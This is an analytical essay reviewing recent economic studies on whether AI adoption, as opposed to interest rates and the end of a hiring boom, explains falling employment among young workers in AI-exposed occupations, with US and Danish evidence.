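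Two explanations fit the pattern better. AI may be replacing beginners while helping experienced staff, or employers may have stopped hiring when borrowing became expensive but avoided layoffs because they remembered how hard it was to find staff in 2021. The decline is concentrated among the youngest workers, as we would expect under either explanation. In a similar comparison for late 2025, the gap is about 15 points for ages 22–24 but only 3 for ages 25–34.

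The recent gap also arose in much the same way as the one after the dot-com crash. Lower hiring contributed 14.3 points then and 14.8 recently, while separations contributed 8.7 and 8.9, leaving out people who start and quit within the same quarter. After 2008, separations mattered much more than hiring. So a decline that comes mostly from lower hiring, like the gap itself, is not specific to AI.

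Each of the three estimates has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points either way, and Meng and Chen do not test whether they are equal, so the true gaps may differ more than the estimates suggest. The recent gap could be noticeably larger than the earlier ones, which would allow for an AI effect on top of an ordinary slump, or it could be smaller.

Meng and Chen calculate the same triple difference for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the 2008–09 recession. Nearly all the results lie between −8 and +8. The post-2022 result of −17.8 is far outside that range, so it doesn't just reflect the usual pattern for young workers in these industries.

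Meng and Chen also test how much of the gap could reflect differences between broad sectors rather than AI exposure. They randomly shuffle the exposure labels among industries 999 times and recalculate the gap each time. Only one shuffle produces a gap as large as the real one. When they shuffle labels only within each broad sector, so that a finance industry can swap only with another finance industry, 120 shuffles do. Young people clearly did badly in sectors with many exposed industries, but it is much less clear that they did worse in the most exposed industries *within* those sectors. A slump in finance and technology would produce that result, but the test could also miss a real effect of AI because some sectors have few industries. Tucker's finding that exposure matters in most sectors is some evidence that the test missed a real effect.

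The household survey adds little support. Meng and Chen find a gap of −12.7 in that survey, but it shrinks to −9.2 and is no longer statistically significant when they leave out the fifth of occupations most sensitive to the business cycle. The gap almost disappears, at −2.0, when they weight every occupation in every state equally, regardless of how many people it employs. Equal weighting slightly widens the gap in the Census Bureau's industry records.

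### A measure of rate sensitivity that barely works

Meng and Chen also try to test the interest-rate explanation directly. They estimate how much employment in each of 300 industries changed in the two years after surprise Fed announcements between 2000 and 2019. They then calculate each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates by averaging the estimates for the industries that employ it.

Excluding the most rate-sensitive fifth of jobs hardly changes the gap between young and older workers, which is −12.0 in the household survey and −19.5 in the industry records. In a second test, jobs are ranked by rate sensitivity instead of AI exposure. If high rates had caused the gap, young workers should have fallen behind in the most rate-sensitive jobs. In the household survey, they appear to have done better in those jobs, by 9.7 points, and in the industry records the gap is a statistically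 insignificant −2.9.

These results don't show that higher interest rates were harmless to young workers, because the measure of sensitivity to rates hardly predicts which industries lost jobs. Industries classed as highly sensitive should have lost jobs relative to others after the 2022 rate increases. Their estimated relative loss was about 3.3%, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 7% to a small gain. With a reliable measure, the results would be strong evidence against interest rates as a cause, but Meng and Chen accept that they can't rule them out.

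None of these studies provides good evidence that jobs exposed to AI are unusually sensitive to interest rates. That makes it hard to accept rates as the main explanation for young workers' losses, but nobody has measured how rate increases affect entry-level office hiring at the end of a technology boom. Researchers could learn more about startups by repeating Tucker's analysis for young companies alone, since the Census Bureau also publishes its records by firm age. Most new firms are restaurants, shops and other small businesses, so the analysis would have to focus on industries such as software, where more young companies depend on venture capital.

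## Comparing firms and workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not

The Fed's interest rate is the same for every American employer, but only some employers use AI. Suppose two insurance brokers each have 100 employees and stop expanding because borrowing has become expensive, but only one installs an AI system. If that broker shrinks to 90 people and the other to 96, high rates could explain the 4 jobs that both lost, and AI could explain the other 6. Exposure scores can't support this comparison because they are the same for both brokers.

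Researchers with data on AI adoption can use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters across thousands of firms. This tests the effect of AI more directly than comparing occupations does, but it has its own problems.

### What can bias the comparison

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons for doing so may also affect hiring. A fast-growing company buys software and hires people at the same time, which makes AI appear to increase employment. A company whose owners want lower costs may buy AI and freeze hiring in the same month, which can make AI appear to reduce hiring. Researchers can check whether hiring trends at adopters and non-adopters already differed before adoption, but this check misses a company whose hiring plans change just as it adopts AI.

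It is also hard to tell who has adopted AI, partly because the answer depends on how a survey asks. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the broader question, 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

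If some supposed non-adopters actually use AI, the comparison understates its effect:

measured effect = true effect × (share of "adopters" using AI − share of "non-adopters" using AI)

Suppose AI reduces employment by 10% at firms that use it. If all the firms classified as adopters use AI, but so do 40% of those classified as non-adopters, the measured reduction is only 10% × (1 − 0.4) = 6%.

The comparison also understates adopters' losses when firms cut hiring before they adopt AI. A firm that stops hiring beginners because it plans to install AI next year still counts as a non-adopter, which narrows the hiring gap between the two groups.

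Adopters can also take business from their rivals. When a job moves from a rival to an adopter, the comparison counts it twice, once as a gain for adopters and once as a loss for non-adopters, as happens when workers move between occupations. If a startup that had not adopted AI lost its customers to an AI product, its layoffs would count in the comparison group and make AI look better for jobs.

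### Firms that advertise for someone to introduce AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identify adopters by their job advertisements. They use data from Revelio Labs, which collects LinkedIn profiles and has nearly 200 million advertisements posted since 2021. They first select the 603,152 advertisements that contain terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", then use a language model to narrow these to the 131,845 in which the employer wants someone to build AI into the firm's work. Any firm that had posted at least one of these by March 2025 counts as an adopter.

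By this definition, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the study (3.7%) adopted AI, and they account for 16% of employment. Employees' LinkedIn profiles suggest that the method identifies real users of AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions on those profiles that mention AI tools rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points at other firms. The method misses firms whose staff use chatbots without a specialist to set them up.

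Adopters differ a good deal from other firms:

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of junior staff in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Share of firms with headquarters in California | 20% | 14% |

Despite these differences, junior employment followed the same path in both groups from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to.

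To compare junior and senior staff at the same firm, Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimate a triple difference with firm-time effects, controlling for sector-wide trends in junior and senior employment. They again find a fall of about 9% in junior employment. The losses are greatest in the occupations most exposed to AI. From late 2022 to early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 log points in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, after subtracting the same difference at other firms.

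Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer junior employees per quarter than they would have if they had followed the path of other firms. Junior departures also fell, by 1.1 per quarter, so layoffs don't explain the decline in junior employment. The drop in junior hiring was probably about 25%, since the average adopter hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior. Hosseini and Lichtinger put it at about 80%, but they compare it with a mean of 5.06 junior hires, which appears to cover all the firms in the study. The lower estimate also fits the employment figures better, because a net loss of 2.9 junior employees per quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 at an average adopter.

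The contents of job advertisements support the idea that AI is taking over junior work. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can help with became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, relative to those of other firms, but not in adopters' advertisements for senior jobs. The result for junior jobs is only marginally significant.

The timing is harder to explain. Adopters began to lose junior staff in the first quarter of 2023, but only about 500 of the 10,433 had advertised for an AI specialist, which is how the study defines adoption, by the end of 2022. The other 95%, as a group, started to lose junior staff before they had adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led managers to stop filling jobs they thought AI would soon do. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which fits this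 explanation. But the adopters include many technology firms, and technology layoffs peaked in January 2023, so the industry's wider cuts could also explain the timing.

A separate event study compares firms before and after they first advertised for an AI specialist. It finds no decline in the two years before the advertisement and an 8% fall in the two years after. This supports AI as the cause, but it is hard to reconcile with a decline that began in early 2023, when most adopters had not yet advertised. Firms may have started using AI before or after they advertised, which would make the advertisement date an imprecise measure of when they adopted it.

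The study also tests whether adopters are unusually sensitive to interest rates. After surprise rate increases between 2015 and 2021, junior employment did not fall more at adopters than at other firms. This counts against interest rates as the explanation, although no increases in those years resembled those of 2022–23. The controls for over-hiring are weaker because the sectors are broad. The information sector, for example, includes both software publishers and newspapers. If software firms over-hired and then froze junior recruitment, the sector controls would remove only part of the effect.

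### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish workers' survey answers about AI to government records of their pay and hours. It covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff and teachers. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and late 2024, each received about 25,000 complete responses, and the second covers 7,000 workplaces.

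*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard's update, follows the workers' records through December 2024. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But the first group already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once Humlum and Vestergaard account for this, the effect on earnings is close to zero, and they can rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. They also find no effect among workers who use chatbots every day or say they save more than an hour a day.

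The comparison between workplaces is more relevant to layoffs. About 43% of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, and 6% banned them. Total hours changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encouraged use as at those that did not, again within 2%. Changes in hiring, departures and the share of early-career workers were also similar.

Denmark has had a decline in early-career employment much like the American one. In the occupations surveyed, the early-career share of employment was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Since these are 43% of workplaces, adoption could explain at most

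0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

of the 0.6-point fall, or a little under a quarter. They mention the wider economy and hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as possible causes of the rest.

Workers' answers suggest why the time they save with AI hasn't led to fewer jobs. About 85% of users say they spend that time on other tasks. AI has also created work, such as checking what a chatbot has written or, for teachers, detecting homework done with AI.

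This is the most convincing of the adoption studies on selection, because the firms that encouraged chatbots look much like those that did not. Firms' size, age and other observable characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. But encouragement is a mild form of adoption, and many workers in the comparison group use AI too. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, 41% of workers had used one at work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged chatbots but provided neither.

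### Firms that pay for AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) combine payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, with Revelio's employment data for 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They count a firm as adopting AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI products, which include chatbots, coding agents and computing power for running models.

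Kharazian and colleagues divide adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months. The top third averaged $33.67 per employee a month and the rest $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. The researchers compare adopters with firms that adopted later and went on to spend a similar amount, rather than with firms that may never want AI.

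Over the first two years, headcount at the heavy spenders was an estimated 10.2% higher than it would have been without AI, and entry-level headcount was an estimated 12.0% higher. The lighter spenders showed no detectable change.

Ramp's title for its announcement of the study, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, is accurate but easily misread as saying that AI caused the hiring. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. Comparing them with later adopters reduces the bias from these differences but does not remove it, especially for startups. Suppose a startup closes its Series B, hires 20 people and buys AI subscriptions for everyone. A similar startup raises its Series B a year later and does the same. During that year, the first startup appears to have grown because it adopted AI, but the new funding paid for both the staff and the software. The gains are concentrated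 in the information sector, where many such startups operate.

The small amounts these firms spent on AI support this doubt. AI initially cost $33.67 per person each month, or less than $1,700 for 50 people, which is far less than the salary of one additional employee. AI may have made these firms productive enough to expand, but any growing company with money would also be expected to spend this little on it.

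Headcount also leaves out contractors, so a startup that stops paying five freelance writers reports no layoffs or change in headcount. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses Ramp's data to study firms that replaced online contract labor with AI. According to a summary by Kharazian and colleagues, firms that had relied heavily on freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut.

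### Why the studies disagree

| | Who counts as an adopter | Data end | Estimated change at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for someone to introduce AI | March 2025 | Junior employment −9%, no break in the trend for senior staff |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No detectable change in hours or in the early-career share |
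| Kharazian and colleagues | Firms in the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee | February 2026 | Headcount +10%, entry-level +12% |

Statistical noise is unlikely to explain the difference between Denmark and the United States. If early-career employment at Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots had fallen by 9% while other employment there stayed the same, early-career workers' 8% share of employment would have dropped by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish data. The period studied doesn't explain the difference either, because the American decline had already reached about 9% by mid-2024.

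Humlum and Vestergaard point out that Danish firms can hire and fire nearly as cheaply as American ones, and that Danes use chatbots about as much as Americans do. But Denmark did not have an American-style venture capital boom, so its employers had less of a boom to recover from.

The difference in what counts as adoption seems more important. An employer can encourage chatbot use with an email, whereas one that hires a specialist is probably trying to change how the work is done. The Census survey suggests that this matters. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported employment reductions because of it. But firms were more likely to report a decrease in employment if they used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in their operations to accommodate it. After accounting for these factors, Bonney and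 colleagues found no significant link between job cuts and how much workers use AI for their tasks. This would explain why chatbots had no visible effect in Denmark even if AI does reduce junior hiring at American firms that build it into their operations. However, the survey covers a single point in time, and firms that were already cutting costs may have invested more in AI.

The two American studies may have opposite results because they cover different firms. Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, while the adopters in the job-advertisement study have 546 employees on average. Large companies may be saving money by hiring fewer beginners while small ones with new funding grow. Or neither result may have much to do with AI, with one mainly reflecting the slump at large technology employers and the other the growth of well-funded startups. A difference in commitment to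 AI can't explain the opposite results, because heavy spenders on AI are also committed to it. The source of the employment figures can't either, because both studies use Revelio's data and define junior or entry-level staff as the lowest two of its seven seniority levels.

The most trustworthy estimate of the effect of encouraging staff to use chatbots is the Danish one, which is close to zero. The effect of building AI into a firm's operations is less certain. A moderate reduction in junior hiring seems more likely than no effect, because the losses at American adopters are concentrated in junior jobs exposed to AI. Evidence that AI adoption increases employment is weaker, although Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues that also links firms' use of GitHub Copilot to more entry-level hiring.

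### What a finding of "no effect" rules out

A study that finds no significant effect may still be compatible with a large one. Meng and Chen work out how much job loss such findings leave possible. They start from the assumption that

change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time spent using AI

The larger *q* is, the more jobs disappear for a given amount of AI use. Their benchmark is the value *q* would have if employers turned all the time that AI saves into job cuts. Surveys suggest that each hour of AI use saves workers about 0.36 hours, so the benchmark is 0.36. At that value, employment would fall by about 3.6% in an occupation where workers use AI for 10% of their work time.

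The paper applies this to its own version of the Yale Budget Lab's comparison between more and less exposed occupations. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by 1.3 log points relative to the less exposed ones, with a 95% range from −5.0 to +7.6. The bottom of that range corresponds to a *q* of 0.39. Since this is above 0.36, the data can't rule out that every hour AI saved led to an equivalent cut in employment.

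This is because workers still used AI for an average of only 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. The calculation implies that the exposed group spends about 13 percentage points more of its time using AI than the other group. Even if employers had turned all the savings into job cuts, relative employment would have fallen by only about 0.36 × 13 = 4.7%, which is just inside the range. The finding does rule out much larger losses, such as a 10% relative fall in employment across all ages, which would have been visible.

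Meng and Chen find the same problem in a second comparison, where the upper limit on *q* is 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35. To calculate these limits, they assume that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, which nobody has verified. They also made some of their choices after seeing the results. An earlier calculation for one version of the test appeared to rule out full conversion of saved time into job cuts, but that result disappeared when they increased the number of simulations from 499 to almost two million. Small differences between these limits and the benchmark therefore don't deserve much weight.

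The Danish data are more informative. Encouragement from employers raises the share of workers who have used chatbots by 35 percentage points, and users save about 3% of their time. If the additional users save as much time as the average user, the extra saving is about 0.35 × 3% = 1% of all working time. The data allow a loss of early-career jobs equal to at most about 0.36% of all jobs, so employers can have turned at most about a third of the saved time into fewer early-career jobs. Beginners could still have been hurt, because a loss of that size would be about 4% of early-career jobs.

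### Startups and coding agents

Little of this data covers young companies that depend on venture capital. Hosseini and Lichtinger include only firms that filled at least 20 new positions between January 2021 and March 2025, which excludes a startup that never grew beyond 12 people. They also use the logarithm of employment, which is undefined at zero, so a startup that closes drops out of the estimates instead of counting as a loss of all its jobs. The Danish studies don't report separate results for startups. The Census survey covers firms of all kinds, but most American firms are small businesses that will never raise venture capital.

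The data also capture little use of coding agents. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the job-advertisement data in March 2025, before agents were widely used. An employer that saw little reason to cut jobs because of a 2024 chatbot might cut them because of a tool that can write and test a whole program.

The Ramp data come closest on both counts, since they include spending on coding agents and many technology companies. However, only firms that adopted AI by early 2024 have two full years of data by February 2026, so the second-year estimates come from firms that started with chatbots, though some will have added agents since. The growth in headcount also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that startups more exposed to GitHub Copilot employed fewer developers. Both could be true if AI lets a startup begin with a smaller team and then grow faster once it has money.

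Adding the dates and sizes of funding rounds to the Ramp data would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare startups that raised similar amounts in the same quarter but spent different amounts on AI, so that new funding would no longer explain the difference in hiring. They could also compare startups that tried to raise money and failed, to see whether those using AI laid off more people, or fewer because they had hired less.
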